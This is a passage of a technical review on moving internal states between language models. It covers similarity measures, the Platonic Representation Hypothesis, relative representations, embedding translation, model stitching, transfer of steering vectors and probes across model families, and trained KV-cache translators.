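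*A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing* (2026) reports translating caches from Qwen2.5-1.5B to Gemma-2-2B as well as within families, so a working translator does not show that the models had to be related. Raw copying is better evidence, but no one has established why it worked in two cases between models of different sizes, from Qwen3-8B to 4B and from Qwen3.5-4B to 9B. Models of different widths cannot start from identical weights, though a developer can derive one from the other or train one on the other's outputs. Villani suggests that shared pretraining or a shared recipe could be the cause, but the experiment did not test this. Separating the causes would require training pairs of models that differ in only one respect, such as the random starting weights, and then swapping their caches.

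## How similar are the internal representations of different families?

Copying raw states has worked mainly between closely related models, but unrelated models may still arrange the same texts in similar ways. In the two-number example, the representations of models A and B differed only by a 90-degree rotation. Two representations are similar up to a given kind of transformation, such as rotation, if some transformation of that kind turns one into the other with little error.

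The claim that two models have similar representations is weaker when more kinds of maps between them are allowed. If only rotations are allowed, every distance and angle between texts must be the same in both models. If any invertible matrix is allowed, the map may also stretch some directions, so two texts can be close together in one model and far apart in the other. If the vectors have more coordinates than there are test texts, a linear map can usually match any target exactly, even random numbers. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) lists shifts, uniform scaling and orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections) among the differences that alignment methods usually allow.

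### Three measures of similarity

To compare two models, researchers run both on the same n texts and collect one vector per text from each. These vectors form the rows of two tables, X and Y, which can have different widths. For the first two measures, researchers also subtract each table's average row from all of its rows.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two models' similarities between texts. The matrix K = XXᵀ holds the dot products of all pairs of texts in one model, and L = YYᵀ holds those in the other. The score is

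CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²),

with each sum running over all pairs i and j. It is 1 if the two matrices are the same apart from overall scale, and 0 if they have nothing in common.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how far apart the two sets of vectors remain after the best possible rotation or reflection, Q. The usual procedure adds zeros to the narrower table and scales both tables so that the squares of their entries add up to 1. The squared distance is then

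min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖² = 2 − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …),

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values of XᵀY, which show how strongly the two models vary together along their main shared directions. A distance of 0 is a perfect match. The calculation also gives Q itself, which can serve as a simple translator. CKA depends on the squares of the same singular values, so the strongest directions dominate it even more.

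Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the k texts closest to each text. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the lists of neighbours of text i in the two models, then

overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

If two lists of ten have three texts in common, that text contributes 0.3.

| Measure | Perfect score | What leaves the score unchanged | What it largely misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1 | Shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scaling | Directions in which the texts vary little |
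| Procrustes distance | 0 | Shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scaling | The same directions, though to a lesser degree |
| Neighbour overlap | 1 | Rotations, reflections, uniform scaling, and anything else that keeps the lists of neighbours the same | Exact distances, the order of the neighbours, and all texts further away |

Models A and B from the example would get a perfect score on all three measures, so a high score does not mean that one model can use the other's raw vectors. A low score can also mislead, because stretching a model's value vectors and adjusting the next weights to compensate lowers its CKA with the original without changing its output.

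### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim about similarity between models is that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even on different kinds of input, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality" (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*).

They suggest three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a proof for an idealised world in which every picture or sentence corresponds to exactly one event. In that world, certain models that learn which observations occur together end up with dot products equal to

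log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. A model of pictures and a model of sentences would then have the same dot products. However, dot products do not determine coordinates, because rotating all the vectors leaves them unchanged. Even in this ideal case, then, one model could not use another's raw vectors.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks were more similar to each other. They then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They averaged each language model's hidden states over all the tokens of a caption, capped the largest values because a few coordinates can dominate, and searched for the pair of layers with the highest overlap in nearest neighbours. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the highest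 score was only 0.16, which means that the two models shared, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. They would share about 0.1 of a neighbour by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong or poor alignment.

### How the evidence has changed

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large models can get higher similarity scores just because they are large. The CKA of two unrelated sets of vectors should be near zero, but it grows with the ratio of coordinates to test items, which was up to eight in this experiment. Deeper models also have an advantage, because taking the highest score over more pairs of layers raises it by chance. Neighbour overlap avoids most of the first problem, since its chance level is k/(n − 1) regardless of width.

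To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption belonged to which image and repeated the whole analysis, including the search over layers. From the shuffled results, they took a threshold τ that chance would exceed only 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score:

calibrated score = max(0, (score − τ) / (1 − τ)).

A CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 thus becomes 0.2. Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, the correction reduced the correlation between language ability and CKA from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation with Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but the correlation with neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that better models increasingly agree about which items are close together, but not about the distances between them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise describes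 the link between performance and similarity as limited to neighbour overlap.

Even this agreement may be coarse. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may just be another vehicle, because the collection contains nothing closer. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap between a language model's nearest neighbours and a vision model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they also enlarged the lists of neighbours to 1% of the collection.

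*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the drop is at least partly due to the size of the collection, since comparing ten neighbours is a stricter test in a larger one. Size alone seems unlikely to explain the drop, because pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 after the same enlargement.

Researchers also disagree about whether stronger language models are still becoming more like vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the recent ones no longer followed the earlier trend on knowledge and reasoning tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the answer depends on the captions. Among 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and overlap was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions, but 0.66 with detailed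 ones written by people. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so caption quality seems to matter more than length.

Other critics object to the idea that models converge on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that statistical similarity cannot establish what a representation is about. For example, a state that occurs for cats and also for small dogs in poor light could represent cats, with occasional mistakes, or it could represent both. Finding the same state in two models wouldn't show which of these is right. A translator between the models can work without an answer, as long as the receiver uses the state the same way the sender does.

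### Language models compared with each other

Most of this debate is about text and images. Language models resemble each other much more closely than they resemble vision models, as one would expect from models trained on overlapping text. On the Wikipedia captions, Herbst and colleagues found an overlap of about 0.5 between many layers of Qwen3-8B and NV-Embed-v2, Nvidia's text-search model. The highest overlap between Qwen3-8B and a vision model was 0.143.

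Koepke and colleagues also tested six language models from several families on captions of objects from the same category, such as one breed of dog. They ranked the distances between these captions in each model, and the rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 across models. The test is demanding because the captions in a category describe similar things. This result is the best evidence here that different families arrange texts in much the same way, at least for descriptions of pictures.

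### Relative representations

If two models agree on the angles between inputs, they can describe each input by its angles to a few shared reference inputs, called anchors. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, proposed this method. Both models first process the same anchors, a₁ to a_m, and keep the resulting vectors. When a new input x arrives, each model computes the cosine of the angle between its vector e(x) and each anchor's vector:

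r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_m))).

This list of cosines, called the relative representation, replaces the original vector. In the example below, model B's vectors are model A's rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in length.

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First anchor, "cat" | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Second anchor, "car" | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| New input, "dog" | (4, 3) | (−6, 8) |
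| Cosine of "dog" with "cat" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cosine of "dog" with "car" | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In model B, for instance, the dot product of "dog" and "cat" is 0 × (−6) + 2 × 8 = 16. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors, 10 and 2, gives 0.8. The rotation and the change of length cancel because they affect the anchors and the new input equally. The comparison doesn't require knowing the rotation, but both models must use the same anchors in the same order. The anchors serve the same purpose as the demonstration in Cope and Schoots's game.

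Moschella and colleagues tested the idea on FastText and Word2Vec, two older sets of word vectors trained on different text. For about 20,000 shared words, the average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01. With 300 random anchors, the average cosine between the relative representations was 0.86. They also combined parts of separately trained networks without further training, which they called zero-shot stitching. For example, a classifier trained on one network's relative representations could take another network's as input.

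*Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) later showed how much this could lose. It repeated the original method and compared it with a new version that changes both the anchors and the measure of similarity. Each new anchor is a weighted average of many examples, with weights learned so that the anchors cover the data well and overlap little. Averaging also reduces the influence of any one model's quirks.

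They replaced the cosine because it changes when a model stretches some directions more than others. If model A's first coordinate were twice as large, "dog" would become (8, 3), and its cosines with the anchors would change from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.94 and 0.35. Their alternative, the whitened inner product, is

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where x and a are the vectors of the input and the anchor, μ is the model's average vector, and Σ is its covariance matrix, which describes how far the vectors spread in each direction. If an invertible matrix M multiplies all the vectors, Σ becomes MΣMᵀ. With the averages already subtracted, the result is

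(Mx)ᵀ (MΣMᵀ)⁻¹ (Ma) = xᵀΣ⁻¹a,

so stretching cancels as well as rotation. The cancellation is exact only without the small adjustment that keeps Σ⁻¹ stable in practice.

The table gives some of their results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100. The classifiers sorted either product reviews into two classes or images into twenty classes. Each language had its own text model.

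| Network that processed the input | Network used to train the classifier | Original method | Learned anchors | First network with its own classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | German text | 67 | 92 | 94 |
| English text | Spanish text | 73 | 88 | 90 |
| RexNet, images | ViT-B, images | 53 | 78 | 82 |
| ViT-S, images | RexNet, images | 71 | 88 | 90 |

With two classes, a score of 67 is not far above guessing, so the improvement is large. The French model wasn't used to learn the anchor weights, so this is a real test on an unfamiliar model. But telling a good review from a bad one requires little information, and the classifier was trained on relative representations. A language model is trained to process its own hidden states, so it couldn't use a list of 300 similarities without retraining or an extra step to convert the list into a hidden state.

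Svendsen and colleagues also compared GPT-2, TinyLlama and Gemma, using each model's hidden state at the last token of each of 3,300 sentences built from templates. They checked whether a sentence's representation in one model was closest to the same sentence's representation in another. Their version of the method did clearly better than the original, which was unstable. The experiment did not require any model to generate text from the result.

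### Translating embeddings without matched examples

Anchors require inputs that both models have processed. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated vectors between models without such inputs. They worked with text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for use in search. They were partly concerned with security, because an attacker who stole a database of these vectors might be able to learn about the original documents.

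Vec2vec uses small neural networks to convert vectors from each model into a shared space and from there into either model's space. These networks train against a discriminator, another network that learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones. This makes the translated vectors resemble real ones as a collection, but a text about cats could still end up with a vector for cars. The training therefore includes three more conditions. A vector must stay roughly the same after conversion into the shared space and back, and after translation into the other model's space and back. Translation must also roughly preserve the dot products between the vectors of different texts.

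Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two separate sets of a million passages, one for each model. They tested whether a translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to any of the others in a batch of 8,192. For the 14 sender–receiver pairs with different underlying networks, the correct vector was the closest 82% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% without translation. The other six pairs combined models built on BERT, an older language model. These pairs are a weak test of the method because their vectors matched 99% to 100% of the time even without translation.

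The paper also reports an average cosine of up to 0.96 between translated and correct vectors, but a high cosine can be misleading. Translations from the GTR model to the E5 model had an average cosine of 0.83 and found the correct vector 84% of the time. A baseline whose matches were almost random also averaged 0.83, presumably because all of E5's vectors point in similar directions.

The translations were much less reliable on unfamiliar material. On medical records, the GTR-to-E5 translator had an average cosine similarity of 0.82, but found the correct record only 1% of the time. Translators from the Granite model found it 60% of the time when translating to GTR and 8% when translating to GTE. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best translator.

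### Why matching sentence embeddings is not enough

A search system mainly needs a text's topic, while a model that continues the text needs its details. Suppose two texts are identical except that one gives a total as 9 and the other gives it as 6. Both models will probably place these texts close together. A translator that confused them could still score well on a test of neighbour overlap, but the receiving model would continue the calculation with the wrong number.

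A sentence embedding also reduces the text to one vector, but a receiver that uses a KV cache needs keys and values for every token at every layer. Good agreement at the best pair of layers is weak evidence of agreement at other layers. Herbst and colleagues found that final layers never reached the highest overlap and were sometimes far below it. Measured similarity also depends on whether states are averaged over tokens. When Huh and colleagues used only the last token's state, they found no strong similarity between language and vision models. Svendsen and colleagues' results suggest that last-token states can match better between language models, but the study used short sentences built from templates.

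Retrieval tests also tolerate errors that generation may not. In Jha and colleagues' test, a translated vector only had to be closer to the right answer than to 8,191 others. A search system can then return the exact stored text, so the translation error doesn't affect the result. A model generating text has no list of candidates to correct the vector against, so its next layer must compute with the inexact numbers. This may partly explain why Cárdenas Piepereit's maps often identified the right state but rarely moved the receiver's output in the right direction.

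## Does an internal state keep its effect when moved into another family?

Similarity measures compare two models' states without testing how the models use them. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites work in which such measures often failed functional tests. They can fail to detect a change that badly damages a network's performance, and react strongly to one that doesn't affect it. A more direct test puts one model's state into another model and measures the second model's behavior.

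### Joining the front of one network to the back of another

The oldest test of this kind is model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015. The experimenter keeps the early layers of network A and the late layers of network B, and puts a small new layer S between them. For an input x, the joined network computes

B_back(S(A_front(x))).

Training adjusts only S. If the joined network classifies images nearly as well as B alone, S can evidently turn A's states into ones that B's later layers can use. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak joined networks of the same architecture, and *Model Stitching* extended the method to layers of different shapes in different architectures.

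A success doesn't prove that A and B represent similar information. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) shows that image classifiers can be successfully joined to models that learned entirely different tasks from different kinds of data, and even to random noise, as long as the noise forms clusters. Suppose the noise has ten clusters, one for each digit. S can learn the task itself by sending each cluster to the region where B represents the matching digit. B then answers "3" when it receives the cluster for "3", although the noise contains no picture of anything.

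Two networks may also rely on different clues. Suppose A recognises fruit by shape and B by colour. If every banana in the photographs is yellow, S can learn to turn "curved" into "yellow", and the joined network will do well even though A's states contain nothing about colour. According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), ordinary stitching doesn't distinguish such a pair from two networks that use the same clues. A joined network can also use clues that neither original network used. Testing compatibility backwards as well as forwards reveals mismatches that the ordinary test misses.

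*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests replacing A with a randomly weighted network as a simpler control. The remaining accuracy shows how much S can learn by itself.

S can learn the task because it is trained on the right answers. A map fitted only to reproduce B's states for the same texts isn't trained on those answers, so it can't succeed in this way. The main experiments with language models below use such maps, so their successes are more informative than those of a stitched classifier.

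### Steering vectors between sizes of one family

A steering vector is a direction that changes a model's behaviour when someone adds it to the model's hidden states. The usual recipe is to run the model on texts that show the behaviour and on texts that don't, and subtract one average state from the other:

v = average state with the behaviour − average state without it.

During generation, the experimenter adds αv to the hidden state at a chosen layer, where α sets the strength.

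Using a sender's vector in a receiver requires a map between their states. Suppose that h_B ≈ Mh_A + b holds for states of the two models on the same text. Adding v to the sender's state changes the mapped state by

(M(h_A + v) + b) − (Mh_A + b) = Mv,

so the receiver should get Mv, and the offset b drops out.

A steering vector is easier to move between families than a message. It is an average over many texts, so errors specific to any one text largely cancel. It also only shifts the receiver's state instead of replacing it, and the test is usually whether one behaviour becomes more or less common.

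Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, computed the map M without running either model on text. They fitted it by least squares to the vectors for 100,000 tokens from the two models' output tables, which convert the final hidden state into token scores. The same map can work at earlier layers because each layer adds its result to the hidden state, so a shift towards a token's vector can persist to the output.

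One paper moved vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy between sizes of Llama 3, and vectors that make text less toxic between sizes of GPT-2. In most cases, a transferred vector had a similar effect to one computed in the receiving model itself. The paper plots these results but doesn't give a number for how much of the effect was lost. The method needs both models to share a list of tokens, so the paper tested it only between models of the same family.

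*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general claim that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, a linear map plus an offset approximately converts one model's hidden states into the other's at some pair of layers. The paper's proposed explanation is that both models draw on one larger set of features and each keeps a different part of it.

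They fitted the map on about ten million tokens and moved vectors between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A transferred vector that changes how often the model refuses requests worked about as well as a native one, based on 15 responses at each strength. They also steered the 9B model on multiple-choice questions, and its preferences under the transferred vector correlated highly with its preferences under the native one. But the same model answered the same questions both times, so its preferences would correlate even if neither vector had any effect. Their formula also adds the offset b, which should cancel out, to the mapped vector, so part of the steering is the same for every behaviour.

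Lee and colleagues found that models in the same family place tokens at similar angles to one another in most of the Llama 3 and GPT-2 models, but not in the Gemma 2 models. The transfer between Gemma 2 models therefore suggests that similar angles are not necessary. A map fitted on hidden states can stretch some directions more than others, which changes the angles. Bello and colleagues leave transfer between families as an open question and name the difference in tokenizers as a major obstacle.

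### Steering vectors between families

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, tested all 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and 30 of those pairs cross families. Their system, MATCHA, doesn't pair layers in advance. To predict layer l of one model, it takes a weighted average over all layers of the other,

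Σ_j α_lj x_j,

where x_j is the state at layer j for the last token of the prompt, and the weights α_lj add up to 1. An attention mechanism computes new weights for each prompt, and a small network then converts the averages into the first model's coordinates.

On 300 test prompts, the converted state was closer to the correct state than to any other 81% to 85% of the time, depending on the relative sizes of the models. This fell to 69% to 76% when the same system had to pair layers by relative depth, with the largest drop between models from different families. Restricting each layer to a single source layer also made the results substantially worse. Heo and colleagues had also found that several sender layers together predict a receiver layer much better than the best single one.

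To steer one model with another model's vector, Sudakov and colleagues converted the first model's state into the second's coordinates, applied the vector there, and converted the resulting change back. They tried several maps for the conversion, and MATCHA did much better than the others when averaged over all pairs of models. But the averages combine pairs from the same family with pairs from different families, and the paper plots them against results for the model's own vector without stating how much of the effect is lost.

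Sadeghi and Becker (2026) give clearer figures in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They fitted linear maps on neutral text between three models from different families, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and moved vectors for truthfulness and positive sentiment in all six directions. Any strong enough push changes a model's output, so they compared the transferred vectors with the receiving model's own at strengths that disturbed its predictions on neutral sentences equally. The transferred vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the model's own vectors.

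| Study | Models | Do the pairs cross families? | Effect compared with a native vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Llama 3 sizes, GPT-2 sizes | No | Similar in most cases, no figure for the loss |
| Bello and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | No | About the same, no figure for the loss |
| Sudakov and colleagues | Seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models | 30 of 42 pairs | Plotted averages over all pairs |
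| Sadeghi and Becker | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 3 12B | Yes | 44% to 93% |

Other results across architectures are harder to interpret. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) reported that steering vectors transferred successfully. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's team mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder trained on the same data that had produced the vectors, and got mixed or negative results from linear maps with an offset. Training on the same data makes the test easier. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that a linear map fitted on unrelated text can still preserve much of the effect.

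*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Agarwal that moved vectors between five models, testing all 20 ordered pairs. The transferred vectors succeeded in 71.0% of cases and the native ones in 68.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the baseline was 65.7%, only about two points below the native vectors, so the test could hardly have detected a loss in transfer.

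*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) projects directions from several families into one space defined by shared anchors, much as relative representations do for single inputs.

Successful steering doesn't prove that the map found the receiver's own version of a concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different vectors produce behaviour that no test of the output can tell apart. A random vector is not enough, though. Sadeghi and Becker also steered their models towards saying "I don't know". On questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, its native vector raised the share of such replies by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 points for a random vector with the same side effect. Vectors from the other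 families achieved 30% to 79% of the native gain.

### Reading a state and changing it

Sadeghi and Becker moved probes between the same models. A probe is also a direction, w, but its purpose is to read a state. The dot product w · h gives a score that is high if, for example, the text is true. The sender's probe works on the sender's states, so a second map M′ first has to convert the receiver's state:

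w · (M′h_B) = (M′ᵀw) · h_B.

The receiver's version of the probe is therefore M′ᵀw. These transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probe's above-chance performance. In 11 of 12 comparisons, they kept a larger share than the steering vector did.

Part of this difference comes from the scale. The native probes were nearly perfect, and near the top of the scale a large loss of separation lowers the score by only a few points. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes kept 65% to 79%, which was still more than steering kept in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Some of the loss in steering may be due to the maps, which explained 48% to 70% of the variation in states on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the test texts. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance for how well each role should transfer, so they describe the result as a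 tendency in three models. The result fits the earlier point that translation errors harm retrieval, which only reads a state, less than they harm generation.

### A well-aligned state that destroyed the answers

A message between agents usually has to convey something specific, which a general push can't do. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) tested whether a state carrying specific information could be passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, two models of one family with the same tokenizer. Both models processed a passage and a question that required several steps of reasoning. A linear map then converted the sender's states from about two-thirds of the way through its layers into states for the same relative depth in the receiver. The map was excellent by the usual measure, with an average cosine of 0.97 between converted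 and correct states.

The table gives the percentage of 396 questions for which the receiver's output contained the right answer.

| What the experimenters did to the receiver's states | Answer present |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8 |
| Took them out and put them back | 8.8 |
| Added a little of the converted states | 9.3 |
| Mixed in more of the converted states | 4.9 |
| Replaced them with the converted states | 0.3 |
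| Replaced them with the converted states, rescaled to the right length | 0.8 |
| Replaced them with converted states from other questions | 0.6 |
| Replaced them with random vectors of the right length | 0.0 |

Adding a little of the internal state produced a gain too small to distinguish from zero. This part of the test was unlikely to show a benefit, because the receiver already had the whole passage and was poor at the task. A text message from the sender also gave no improvement, at 8.3%.

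Replacing the receiver's states with its own did no harm, so the replacement procedure itself works. The states converted from the other family were about 80 times too short, because the map was trained on states scaled to a length of 1, but correcting the length barely helped. Converted states from the right question did hardly better than those from other questions, so there is no sign that they carried information specific to the question.

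A cosine of 0.97 still leaves an error of about a quarter of the vector's length, which can exceed the part of the vector that distinguishes one text from another. Suppose a model represents "yes" as (10, 1) and "no" as (10, −1). The cosine between these vectors is 0.98 because they share the large first number. A map that always swapped them would therefore score 0.98 while getting every answer wrong.

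The replacement also seems to have covered every token of the prompt, including the first, whose unusual state many models depend on, whereas Ramesh and Li's successful transfers replaced only the last token's state. The experiment therefore doesn't show that translated states are useless in general, and Zhang and Xin limit their conclusion to this pair of models, this task and a linear map. Still, a high cosine similarity can't be taken as a sign that a receiver can use the message, even within one family.

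### The four-model injection study

Cárdenas Piepereit's study tested similarity, retrieval and intervention in turn on the same four models. Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B are decoders, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The fourth model is Google's FLAN-T5-base, and the study took its states from the encoder, where tokens attend in both directions.

The similarity test used 12 pairs of related words or concepts and 12 pairs of synonyms. For Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, it also compared versions of both models with random weights, to measure how similar they are without training. The table gives the scores at the middle layers, with the Procrustes result expressed so that higher means more similar.

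| Measure | Random weights | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap | 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| CKA | 0.81 to 0.82 | 0.013 to 0.015 |
| Procrustes | 0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 |

The untrained networks scored as far more alike than the trained ones on CKA and Procrustes. Only neighbour overlap gave the expected order, with the trained networks more alike. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the CKA and Procrustes results to a few very large coordinates in the trained models. The small number of test items may also have contributed, since Gröger and colleagues showed that CKA rises when vectors have many more coordinates than there are items.

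The similarity seems to reflect topic more than exact meaning. In Qwen2 and Mistral, related concepts were closer together than chance would explain at every layer tested, but this was true of synonyms only in Mistral. CKA was higher between decoders (0.16 to 0.42) than between a decoder and FLAN-T5 (at most 0.11). Neighbour overlap showed no such division, ranging from 0.19 to 0.43 between decoders and from 0.10 to 0.40 between a decoder and FLAN-T5.

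For the next test, a small neural network learned to convert one model's middle-layer state for a question into another's. The converted state counted as correct if, out of 20 candidates, it was closest to the right one. In the final test, the receiver had only the prompt "Answer:". The converted state replaced the state at the prompt's last token after a middle layer, and the receiver then wrote 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the receiver's representation of that text was closest to its representation of the right question. Chance is 5% in every column.

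| Sender → receiver | Right state identified | Output closest to the right question | The same, with another question's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → FLAN-T5 | 5% | – | – |

Conversion networks with random weights identified the right state 5% to 15% of the time, so the results for the decoders depended on training. Results at each stage were a poor guide to results at the next. FLAN-T5 stayed at chance even though its neighbour overlap with Qwen2 was within the range for pairs of decoders, and Qwen2 and Mistral, the pair with the best retrieval, had no success in the final test.

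Even when the output was closest to the right question, Phi-3 typically did not answer it. Given the state for "What is the square of 9?", it wrote about the area of a triangle. When the state came from a question about how many wheels a bicycle has, it wrote about how many legs animals have. The state seems to have conveyed the kind of question, a calculation or a count, but not the particular number or object, so it would be useless to an agent that needs the answer to a calculation. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the experiment moved a "vehicle", a pattern of activity with a measurable effect, but does not claim that its meaning moved with it.

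The one positive result is also fragile. Its 23.3% rate is seven successes in 30 trials, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 40%. After correction for testing three pairs, the p-value is 0.047, just below the conventional 0.05 threshold. This calculation treats the 30 trials as independent, but they came from ten questions with three attempts each. The seven successes could have come from as few as three questions, which would be much weaker evidence.

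The study is a preprint by a single author, who discloses that AI agents wrote the code, ran the analysis and drafted the text. In its favour, the criteria for success were written down before each test, and the full output of all 180 trials is public. Its largest model has 7 billion parameters, and both Phi-3 and Mistral ran in a compressed 4-bit form. Cárdenas Piepereit suggests that the failures with Mistral may be due to compression, the model's size, its lack of instruction training or a poor choice of layer. Compression can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-3 was also compressed and did respond.

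The study reports no trial in which Mistral received its own state for a question, inserted in the same way. Such a trial would have helped to separate these explanations. If Mistral had also failed with its own states, the procedure would be at fault, and the result would not be evidence about transfer between families.

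## How do trained translators connect two families, and how well do they work?

Most of the maps in those experiments learned only to reproduce the receiver's states. A trained translator usually converts a whole KV cache, and its training also rewards correct answers from the receiver. Both language models stay frozen. The extra reward should help because it penalises only errors that change the receiver's output. But a translator trained on answers can learn part of the task itself, which is also a problem in model stitching.

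### One translator, step by step

Chen and colleagues call their method dense alignment because it supplies keys and values for every layer and every KV head of the receiver. In their only test between families, they send caches from Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B. Suppose Mistral reads the sentence "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and Qwen3 has to use what Mistral computed from it.

1. Mistral processes the sentence and stores its cache, without writing any text.
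2. The translator undoes the rotation that marks each key's position, using Mistral's rotation rates.
3. For each layer of Qwen3, it takes the Mistral layer at the same relative depth.
4. Within that layer, it pairs the KV heads by number. Receiver head g, counting from zero, gets its input from sender head g mod G, where G is the number of sender heads. If the sender has four heads and the receiver eight, each sender head serves twice. If the sender has more heads than the receiver, the translator ignores the extra ones.
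5. A small neural network converts each key or value vector z into T(z) = W₂σ(W₁z + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a smooth nonlinear function. Every receiver head at every layer has one such network for keys and another for values.
6. A learned gate between 0 and 1 scales the result for each head.
7. The translator rotates the new keys at Qwen3's rates, and Qwen3 uses the cache as if it came from an earlier part of its prompt.

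The converted cache has one entry for each of Mistral's tokens, so Qwen3 works with a sentence that its own tokenizer might have split differently. The networks are large because they expand each vector to 16 times the sender's head size before reducing it again. With 128-number vectors and Qwen3-4B's 288 KV heads, they have about 300 million trained parameters.

Step 4 is hard to justify in theory, because the order of a model's heads is arbitrary and each receiver head can use only the sender head paired with it. Step 3 uses a single sender layer, although Heo and colleagues found that using several predicts a receiver layer much better. Chen and colleagues did not remove the steps one at a time, so their results don't show how much each step contributes.

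Training has two stages. In the first, both models read the same text, and the translator learns to turn the sender's cache into the receiver's own. It minimises

L_rec = Σ over layers and KV heads of (‖K̃ − K‖² + ‖Ṽ − V‖²),

where K̃ and Ṽ are the converted keys and values, and K and V are the receiver's. Since the tokenizers differ, the loss counts only positions where tokens of both models end at the same character. This stage takes 30,000 steps on OpenHermes, a general collection of instructions and responses.

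A converted cache can be numerically close to the right one and still fail, as Zhang and Xin's experiment showed for hidden states. The second stage therefore trains the translator on what the receiver writes:

L_gen = −Σ over t of log p(y_t | y₁, …, y_(t−1), C̃, X_R).

Here y is a worked solution, C̃ is the converted cache, and X_R is the source text the receiver reads directly. X_R contains the question in half of the examples and is empty in the other half, so the same translator has to work for a receiver that already has the question and for one that depends on the message. This stage lasts 2,000 steps and uses questions from GSM8K, the algebra part of the competition mathematics set MATH, and the science set ARC-Challenge.

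### Other ways to use the sender's state

Dense alignment gives the receiver an additional stretch of memory. In *Cache-to-Cache*, often shortened to C2C, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) instead correct the cache the receiver already has. Both models must read the same input. At each receiver layer n, a trained module F compares the two caches and computes a correction:

new cache = C_n + F_n(C_n, S_m),

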